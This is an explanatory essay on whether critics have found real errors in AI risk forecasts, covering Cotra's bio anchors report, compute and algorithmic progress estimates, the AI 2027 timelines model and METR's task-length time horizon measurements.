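# Whether Outside Critics Have Found Real Errors in AI Risk Forecasts

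## How AI risk forecasts are built, and what counts as a real error

An AI risk forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, how likely it is to do enormous harm, or both. A handful of research groups, most of them nonprofits, produce the best-known ones. People who advise governments cite these forecasts, and sceptics attack them, either for bugs in the code or for giving a date or a percentage at all. Telling these two kinds of complaint apart takes some knowledge of how a forecast is built.

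### The parts of a forecast

Many forecasts start from compute, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A system's training compute is the total used to train it, perhaps 10^25 FLOP for a large one. The research group Epoch AI tracks such quantities. In *The Epoch Brief*, its staff Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, a doubling time of about nine months.

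Developers also find ways to train models with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a given test score took 9 × 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10^24 now, the algorithms have become three times as efficient. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling the first and tripling the second gives six times the effective compute. The best-known forecast of this type is the 2020 "bio anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). The report estimated how much compute powerful AI would need by comparing it with the human brain.

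Compute is only an input, so forecasters also want a measured trend in what AI can do. The one they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR pays skilled people to attempt a task and uses their working time, the human baseline, to assign the task a length. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people complete in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a two-hour task. The two hours are human working time, and agents typically finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

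A model then extends the trend. A one-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches eight hours after a year and 64 after two. The forecaster has to make two difficult choices that the data do not settle. The first is the shape of the curve. Under superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, say four months, then 3.6, then 3.2, and the forecast dates come much sooner. The second is how long a horizon amounts to the ability the forecaster cares about. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used the "superhuman coder" in the forecast behind its scenario *AI 2027*. This is an AI that does every coding task of the best AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. An AI that wrote excellent code but could not debug a large training run would not meet that definition.

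Since nobody knows the right doubling time, a careful forecaster gives each uncertain number a range and runs the model thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges. The resulting dates form a timeline, a probability distribution over when AI reaches the milestone. One standard check is a backcast, which runs the model backwards, for instance from 2025 to 2022, to see whether it reproduces what already happened. The other is a sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time, such as a doubling time of five months instead of four, to see how much the forecast changes.

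People usually quote a timeline as a single year, commonly the mode or the median of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is the middle of 2030. Both are correct summaries of the same forecast, though they are three years apart. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists four newspapers that compared the group's old mode with a newer figure calculated from median values, which made the change in its forecast look larger than it was.

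The published forecast may also differ from the model's output. In April 2025, two versions of the project's model produced medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, put his own median at 2030, partly because he thought the model might be flawed. A critic can therefore show that a model is wrong without refuting the forecast, though the forecast then has less support.

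A scenario presents a timeline as a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the one in *AI 2027* as "one of many possible futures" and said that they aimed for predictive accuracy. Lifland conceded in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that these aims conflict, because vague statements are more likely to come true but detailed ones are more useful to think with. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true as written, though it may still be the best single guess available.

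Some forecasts come from asking people rather than from building models. The group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about future progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments that bring AI specialists together with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments who are usually not AI specialists. The result is often a probability of catastrophe. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites these figures to show how widely such estimates vary. It also notes that the participants' written reasons contained hardly any quantitative modelling. These probabilities therefore depend little on the other parts of AI risk forecasting, so an error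 in a curve of time horizons doesn't change them, nor does a biased sample of survey respondents affect the curve.

### Who counts as outside

In the strict sense, an outside critic is someone who doesn't work for the forecasting group or an allied AI safety organisation and doesn't share the group's broad view of AI risk. Many of the people who have found notable problems meet that definition only in part, so it is better to treat "outside" as a matter of degree.

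Academics with no tie to the field are the most clearly outside critics, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor is plausibly one. When METR added open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026, he called the change welcome and said much more work was needed, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sceptics who post on the field's own forums are closer to the forecasters. A physicist who writes as titotal published a long attack on the AI 2027 timelines model on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the forecasters' colleagues would read it. titotal also accepted $500 from the forecasters for the mistakes the post exposed and responded to their contest for rival scenarios, and so is a sceptic with some ties to them. Commissioned reviewers are closer still, since the forecaster chooses them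 and often pays them.

Insiders can also be quite harsh critics. METR's (2026) note on the limits of time horizons gives error bars of roughly a factor of two in each direction, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Insiders also disagree about the conclusions, and even a large disagreement doesn't make someone an outsider. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040.

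The forecasters are less independent of one another than they may appear. Cotra now works at METR. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a main source of money for the AI Futures Project and has also recommended grants to METR. Epoch AI analysed a 2025 forecasting survey jointly with the AI Futures Project. The project also built its model on METR's measurements, so agreement between the two groups is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate lines of evidence would be. This seems to be the best reason to care whether critics come from outside the group. People who share data, funders and assumptions can miss the same errors, although a critic's distance from the group doesn't affect whether the criticism is right.

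### Four questions for any criticism

We can judge whether a criticism of a forecast is right mainly by asking a few questions. Can someone else reproduce the flaw, or has the forecaster conceded it? How far, and in which direction, does fixing it move the result? What did the forecaster change?

Reproducing an error requires open data and code, and METR publishes both for its time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses them to recompute the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. It finds that between about two and 30 minutes, a task's length hardly affects how difficult it is for an AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Others can check this by redoing the fit. Forecasters can also confirm an error by conceding it. METR's public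 log of updates records that in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its own curve-fitting.

Outside critics cannot always check a forecast against its evidence. METR's most influential recent finding is its estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Critics outside both organisations can question the published reasoning but cannot rerun the analysis.

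A real flaw can matter very little. METR treats each human baseline as a known quantity, although some rest on one or two attempts and some on estimates. ErnestScribbler's forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would move the crossing of a fixed threshold by about five months. That is small for a timeline that spans decades, but it might decide whether a claim about one named year is correct.

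Errors sometimes make an alarming forecast less alarming than it should be. This possibility gets too little attention, perhaps because people assume that mistakes in such forecasts exaggerate the risk. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, the AI time horizons rose by 28 to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are longer than the times from successful attempts suggest. Kokotajlo gives a bigger example in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He reports that an older model by Tom Davidson contained badly mistaken parameters, and that correcting them moves its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. This is one forecaster's account of another's model, and it supports his own argument, but a reader with the model can check it.

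The forecaster's response to criticism is the hardest evidence to interpret. A logged correction or a bounty is clear enough, but a changed date is harder to interpret because new evidence arrives at the same time as criticism. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033. He attributes the move both to corrections to the model and to "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Nobody can say exactly how much of the two-year change was due to the critics.

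### A flawed method and a wrong date

The four questions deliberately leave out whether the forecast came true, because a forecast built on an error can still come true. Suppose that in January 2027 a bridge has 48 spans left to build, and its crew completes two a month. Ben divides 48 by two and forecasts that the bridge will open in January 2029. Anna's spreadsheet counts the crew twice, so she divides by four and forecasts January 2028. A colleague points out the double counting, but Anna doesn't change her forecast. The city then unexpectedly hires a second crew of the same size, and the bridge opens in January 2028. Anna's date was right and Ben's was a year off, but the colleague had still found a real error in her spreadsheet. Ben's method would still be the better one to use for the next bridge, with an allowance for the chance of a second crew.

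In 2025 critics found mistakes in the AI 2027 timelines model that had made its dates too early, and the AI Futures Project later replaced it with a new model. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that the new model had missed in the opposite direction. They read METR's assessment of Anthropic as implying that AI has sped up progress there to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI. If it does arrive then, the 2025 model will look good in hindsight, but the bugs critics found will still count as errors. As of early December 2026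 it has not arrived, so the outcome cannot yet count for either side. Even once the outcome is known, it will be weak evidence of whether a forecast probability was right. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 30% chance has made no mistake if it fails to happen, as it will most of the time.

Much criticism is noise, meaning that it names no checkable flaw, or names one whose correction changes nothing. "This is science fiction" is noise of the first kind. It may express a sound instinct, but it gives no one anything to look up, rerun or fix. The newspapers' confusion of mode and median produced the second kind, since clearing it up changed the headlines but none of the forecasts. Whether an objection is noise can also depend on the claim it targets. The uncertainty in METR's human baselines barely affects a claim about the doubling time, but it matters a great deal to a claim that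 a particular AI has a horizon of exactly five hours.

Sweeping objections need more care, because some do identify a flaw. The essay on extinction probabilities argues that no track record could reveal a forecaster who habitually overstates rare risks. It calculates that if two forecasters were identical except that one never went below 1%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, under a standard scoring rule, to be 95% sure which was better. Anyone can check this calculation. If it is right, no corrected percentage can replace the old one, and the remedy is to stop treating such a percentage as a measurement.

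## Compute and algorithmic progress as forecasting inputs

The inputs to Ajeya Cotra's bio anchors report are unusually easy to check because there are now six years of data on them. One input was badly wrong, which made powerful AI look further away than it should have. Most of the people who pointed this out at the time worked on AI safety themselves.

### How bio anchors reached 2050

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", an AI whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report is more than 200 pages long, though Open Philanthropy described it as "informal", according to Alexander (2022) in *Biological Anchors*. She considered separately how much compute such a model would need with the algorithms of 2020 and when somebody could pay for that compute.

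Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra asked how much computation it took to produce the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. The answer depends on where one starts counting. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report lists six possibilities, the "anchors" of the title.

The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate and covers one person growing up. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP a second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, so the total is about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this was far too low and raised the median to 10^28, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature and developers had already come within a factor of ten of 10^24 without producing transformative AI. The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate and covers every animal since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any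 one time and that each computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, which gives a median of 10^41 FLOP.

Most of her weight went to three neural network anchors in between. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates them with a formula that amounts to this:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs while processing one second's worth of human experience. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the "effective horizon length", the seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This differs from METR's time horizon. D is the number of these stretches of experience that training requires, and it rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. She expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain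 has synapses.

The horizon length, H, was her biggest source of uncertainty, since she found any value from one second to several years plausible. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to plan a research programme might not get it for years. With a horizon of 3 × 10^4 seconds, about eight hours, and 10^14 stretches of experience, the formula gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the median of her medium-horizon anchor. The genome anchor uses the same F with long horizons, but assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

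| Anchor | Median compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Better algorithms halve this every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 15% | 3 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 20% | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years |

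Epoch AI's guide puts some of these medians up to ten times higher or lower. Cotra kept the remaining 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor was too low. She then took a weighted average of the anchors, treating each as a wide range rather than a point. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have 30% of the weight, and including that anchor brings the total to 60%, so the median requirement falls somewhere around 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with roughly 10^23 FLOP, which is about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less.

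The second half of the report estimates how quickly developers could close that gap. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also expected better algorithms to reduce the amount of computation required, at the rates in the table. The combined result was about an 8% probability that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

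She also published a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036 in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive one.

### A growth rate that was too low

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) puts the actual growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra assumed. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he judges Cotra's report from within the same tradition. His figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, against Epoch AI's measurements.

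Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 / log10(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor. At 3.6-fold growth per year, that is 12 / 0.556, or 21.6 years. At 10.7-fold, it is 12 / 1.029, or 11.7 years. Counting from 2020, developers would reach the same requirement in about 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one.

The 3.6 figure is less certain than the 10.7. Alexander also gives 3.6 for the measured growth of physical compute alone, which may be a coincidence or a slip. Crox's own write-up gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model and about 12-fold as measured. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply out to roughly 2.5-fold: 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for chip prices and between 1.26 and 1.41 for most of the algorithms. At that rate, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, which happens to end in 2050. A figure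 of 3.6 would fit the faster build-up she expected before 2025. Whichever is right, her growth rate was far too low, and the simple division gives a resulting delay of between 10 and 19 years.

Most of the shortfall came from algorithms. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, so they roughly foresaw the data centre boom. They left out the lengthening of training runs, which added a small error. But they put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI measured about 200%, a tripling. If we take the 3.6-fold figure at face value, correcting only the algorithms raises the growth rate to 8.3-fold, which crosses the gap in 13 years, compared with 18 years if we correct only the physical compute.

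Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. This is a 1.7-fold improvement a year, already well short of threefold. Cotra then slowed the rate further, to a halving every two to three and a half years, because she thought researchers make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. The choice of study and the adjustment both pushed her forecast later, but the choice of study had the larger effect. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become an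 easy task, and most of the gains on it had already been made.

She had warned her readers about this input. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on it than on any of the model's other three main parts. She expected many readers to want to change it.

Cotra's cap on the total gain from algorithms would also have needed correcting. She set it at a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. At the rate of progress she assumed, reaching the cap would take about 20 years, so it hardly affected her median. If efficiency tripled every year, reaching it would take a little over six years, and correcting the rate without raising the cap would change the forecast much less than correcting both.

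Crox's rerun of Davidson's model is the best evidence of how much the error mattered, and shows a smaller effect than Alexander's summary suggests. Alexander writes that Epoch AI's numbers bring the model's date to 2030. In Crox's calculation, those numbers alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a separate judgement that the AIs of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average over several scenarios was 2030. He called the growth correction uncontroversial and the other change debatable. The undisputed error therefore shifted that model's date by five or six years, which is still a large effect for one neglected input.

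### What the critics said at the time

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who writes about language models, argued that the whole report amounted to little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. Given enough decades of cheaper chips, even the evolution anchor becomes affordable. He also noticed the faulty number, remarking in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra admitted to having barely looked into the subject.

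Alexander thinks the aside was right and the main criticism wrong, because developers now look likely to build the AI in question before Moore's law ends. That seems fair, but nostalgebraist only told readers to trust the numbers less and didn't say that better numbers would bring the date forward. Nostalgebraist is partly an outsider, since he didn't work on the forecast but wrote for many of the same readers.

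In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn argued that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed. His own version of the model had a median of 2036, with a 10% chance by 2025. He also objected that she had entered the halving times as single fixed values. If she had given algorithmic growth a range from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, the time to cross twelve orders of magnitude would have ranged from about 22 years down to 13, making the input's importance obvious. Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra, and by then Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had estimated that the compute needed for image classification was halving every nine months. He is not an outside critic, though, since he went on to lead Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

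David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected to averaging anchors whose frameworks contradict one another. He pointed out that when several uncertain measurements concern the same quantity, the correct procedure is to multiply their probability distributions and rescale the result. If one anchor centres on 10^30 FLOP and another on 10^40, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, averaging leaves two separate humps. Multiplying produces a single peak at 10^35, five standard deviations from the centre of either anchor. Roodman took such a conflict as a reason to look for one framework that could reconcile the others, and he sketched one that combined a single brain's learning with evolution's longer search.

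Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that the anchors are rival hypotheses, not repeated measurements. They argued that a transformative model needs either short horizons or long ones, and that if nobody knows which, forecasters should take a weighted average of the possibilities. The reply is correct for the anchors as Cotra defined them. The dispute also has little effect on the forecast date, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. According to Alexander, using only the most plausible anchor, a human-sized brain with horizons of hours to days, barely changes the result.

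Kokotajlo moved the centre of the distribution by replacing only Cotra's estimate of the compute required, which gave a median of about 2030. He has long maintained that this estimate matters more than all the other inputs. He and Alexander can both be right, because the slower the growth rate, the more the forecast depends on the compute requirement, which Cotra based on a guess about the brain. Changing the requirement by four orders of magnitude shifts the date by a decade if growth is 2.5-fold a year, but by less than four years if it is 10.7-fold.

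Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, rejected the approach entirely. He argued that nobody knew how the computation in a brain relates to the computation an AI needs, so even a careful average of guesses about it was still a guess. He later pressed Kokotajlo on the same point, arguing that if the spreadsheet could produce 2030 or 2050 depending on the user's preferences, the user probably had a date in mind before running it. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then. He said he could not name a date himself, but if he had to choose, he would call Cotra's forecast too late rather than too early.

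Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's report underestimated the speed of AI progress, but his reason has held up less well. He expected something to replace existing methods, whereas most of the additional speed came from steady improvements to them. Some of his readers count the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, as the shift he had in mind. Alexander replies that the change shows up in METR's time horizons but not in anything Cotra was measuring, and that it is probably too small to explain her error. Yudkowsky's argument did not identify a number in the report that needed correcting.

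Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this critique attacked assumptions Cotra had not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific weaknesses that people had raised but defends the method as a way to set limits. This defense has some merit, because training one gigantic model with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force route, so the year in which it becomes affordable is a rough latest date for transformative AI. But Cotra also published a median and an 8% chance of arrival before 2030, and a latest date can't justify a probability that low. She even suspected that the model overstated the chance of early arrival, because regulation and other bottlenecks might cause delays.

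Superforecasters, who had the least stake in the field, did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about several of the same inputs in its 2022 tournament. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. GPT-4 had probably already cost about $50 million by the end of 2022. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million, more than the superforecasters expected for 2050. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about 2.5 times too high, a much smaller error. A researcher who had worked with the institute judged that the tournament's participants may have come closer than Cotra on algorithms. But putting their answers on prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model would have moved its median from about 2050 to about 2090.

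Davidson's model attracted similar advice from Kannegieter, who gave five arguments for a later median and published them at Davidson's encouragement. Cotra wrote in 2022 that for two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. Almost everyone outside her circle, including economists and machine learning researchers, would probably have said the opposite, she wrote. She admitted to being less curious about that opposing view than she ought to be, though in this case her circle was right that her timelines were too long.

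Alexander also recalls the usual complaints about hype and meaningless probabilities, none of which would have led anyone to the algorithmic growth rate.

### The cost of ever larger training runs

"AI and Compute", published by OpenAI in 2018, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This is about 11.5-fold growth a year, before counting any gain from algorithms. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, objected that nobody could keep paying for growth at that rate.

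A rough calculation supports their objection. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. If compute had then grown 11.5-fold a year while prices halved every 2.5 years, the cost of a training run would have risen almost ninefold a year, to about $240 billion in 2025 and $18 trillion in 2027, more than half of US GDP. By 2022 Epoch AI had also concluded that OpenAI's estimate was too high, and there were signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

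So the critics of "AI and Compute" were right, and in this case the correction implies later dates. It barely changed the bio anchors forecast, because Cotra had never extended that trend and expected growth to slow after 2025. The slower trend that replaced it is still very fast. By early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that physical training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, with about 2.6-fold coming from higher spending and the rest mostly from cheaper and better-used hardware. New AI capacity worldwide, which covers more than any one training run, has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count.

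These newer trends run into the same cost problem a few years later. Crox therefore projected that compute growth would slow towards 2.5-fold a year by 2030, as the price of a single developer's data centres approached $1 trillion. He expected energy to become a serious constraint at around 10^29 FLOP, and chips and data at around 10^30. GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so physical compute could grow by only four or five more orders of magnitude from there before reaching those limits. Much of the remaining progress would have to come from better algorithms, so forecasts beyond 2030 depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

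### Whether algorithmic progress has a single rate

Epoch AI's threefold figure, which exposed Cotra's error, also has weaknesses. Researchers estimate such figures by comparing models from different years, but few models are suitable, and those were evaluated on different tests. The newer models were also trained on better data, and the effect of better data is hard to separate from that of better algorithms. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge these limits.

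In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the published literature still left the total under a hundredfold.

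Much of the unexplained gain depended on scale. Around 2017 the field began to move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models and grows with training compute. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the move to transformers.

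The original 22,000-fold gain over eleven years works out to about 2.5-fold a year, and the 6,900-fold gain to 2.2-fold. For small models, the gain was at most a hundredfold, or 1.5-fold a year, which isn't far from what Cotra assumed. Her figure was roughly right for small models but badly wrong for the largest ones, which her forecast was about. The verdict on bio anchors still stands, but the difference between small and large models weakens the case for multiplying physical compute by a fixed yearly factor for algorithms. If the biggest gains appear only at larger scales, a slowdown in physical compute also slows measured algorithmic progress, and a forecast that treats the two as independent will give a date that is too early.

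It is hard to say how much too early the forecast would be. The MIT group has worked with Epoch AI on such estimates before, so the criticism comes from people close to the forecasting work. Crox had already allowed for a version of it in his conservative scenario, where algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year. That scenario reaches full automation around 2035 or 2036, though it also assumes slower hardware growth and a larger gap between today's AI and full automation. On those numbers, the measurement dispute could push the forecast a few years later, but hardly back to 2050.

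### What Cotra and her successors changed

Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, two years after her report. Her median moved from 2050 to about 2040, and she gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 35% by 2036. One of the changes corrected a mistake. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, because three smaller errors in the same direction multiplied together. At the growth rates she was using, a factor of ten corresponds to about two years.

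The larger changes were matters of judgement. She now thought that AI could be transformative without automating all of science, since automating AI research would soon lead to the rest. Writing code also gives quick feedback, which made short horizons more plausible and lowered her estimate of the compute required. She added an anchor for scaling up language models like GPT-3. She also accepted that investment would speed up research on chips and algorithms, where previously she had extended the old trends. None of her main revisions was just a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Her new median date was better, but the worst number in the report went largely uncorrected, so a reader who looked only at the new median would have learned little about what was wrong with the old one.

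The people she thanked for these arguments included the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, along with Kokotajlo and Davidson. All of them shared her concern about AI.

Davidson then built the idea about investment into a model. His 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that this would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, but the model's median for the transition was only three years because AI would by then be speeding up the research. Davidson started from nearly the same slow rate of algorithmic progress as Cotra, however. Including feedback from automation made the median date about ten years earlier, but the error in that rate remained until Crox replaced the inputs two years later. In his reply to titotal, Kokotajlo credited corrected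 parameters with moving this model's forecast a decade earlier, but Crox attributes only about half of that shift to the growth rates.

The AI Futures Project's current model still relies on effective compute but no longer uses the brain as a reference point. Its forecasters use METR's measurements of time horizons on coding tasks to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer would need. This replaces Cotra's least certain guess with a measurable quantity, and the forecast now depends on how well METR measures that quantity.

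## Measuring AI progress by the length of tasks

METR's time horizons underlie many current forecasts, including the one behind *AI 2027*. Outside critics have criticized nearly every step of the measurement, and most of the flaws they describe are real. But METR had already reported many of these flaws, and few have much effect on the long-run trend. The more serious doubt is about the longest tasks, because METR has timed the fewest people on them and the newest models' horizons now fall in that range.

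### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues, introduced task length as a measure of AI progress in March 2025. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* breaks down the 170 tasks it used. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research tasks of at least eight hours. One long task is to write code that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies. Experts spent an average of nearly 24 hours on it, according to *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. Marcus and Davis criticize the measure but praise the tasks as diverse, interesting and of high quality.

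Each AI attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the length of the task. The formula in METR's March 2026 note on its modelling choices simplifies to this:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in human time. METR fits the other two numbers separately for each AI. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

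80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is three hours. If β is 0.6 and h is unchanged, it is about 70 minutes. The second pair of h and β values is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples of families, of tasks within them and of attempts, and refitting the curve each time. It then reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

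METR then plots the horizons against the AIs' release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space. The points fall roughly on a straight line, and from 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen point out that METR doesn't use the release dates to fit the curves, so the method doesn't build in the exponential growth.

### The people who set the task lengths

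Witkin mainly criticises METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR recruited the people it timed mostly through its employees' professional networks, and it had 286 successful attempts across the 97 HCAST tasks, just under three per task. He argues that nobody can generalise from so few people, drawn from one social circle, to humans in general.

Witkin also objects to how METR paid its baseliners. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more money by working slowly. Anyone who succeeded also received a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person received a bonus of the full hourly rate times that average. Witkin thinks the typical baseliner still gained by going slowly, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose three people work at $75 an hour on a task that averages six hours. An extra hour earns $75 and the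 speed bonus is $450, so the extra hour loses money only if it cuts the chance of being fastest by more than 17 percentage points. Individual times vary so widely in METR's data that it would cut that chance by only about six points. Baseliners therefore had an incentive to work slowly, but METR asked them to work as fast as they could, and nobody knows how many slowed down.

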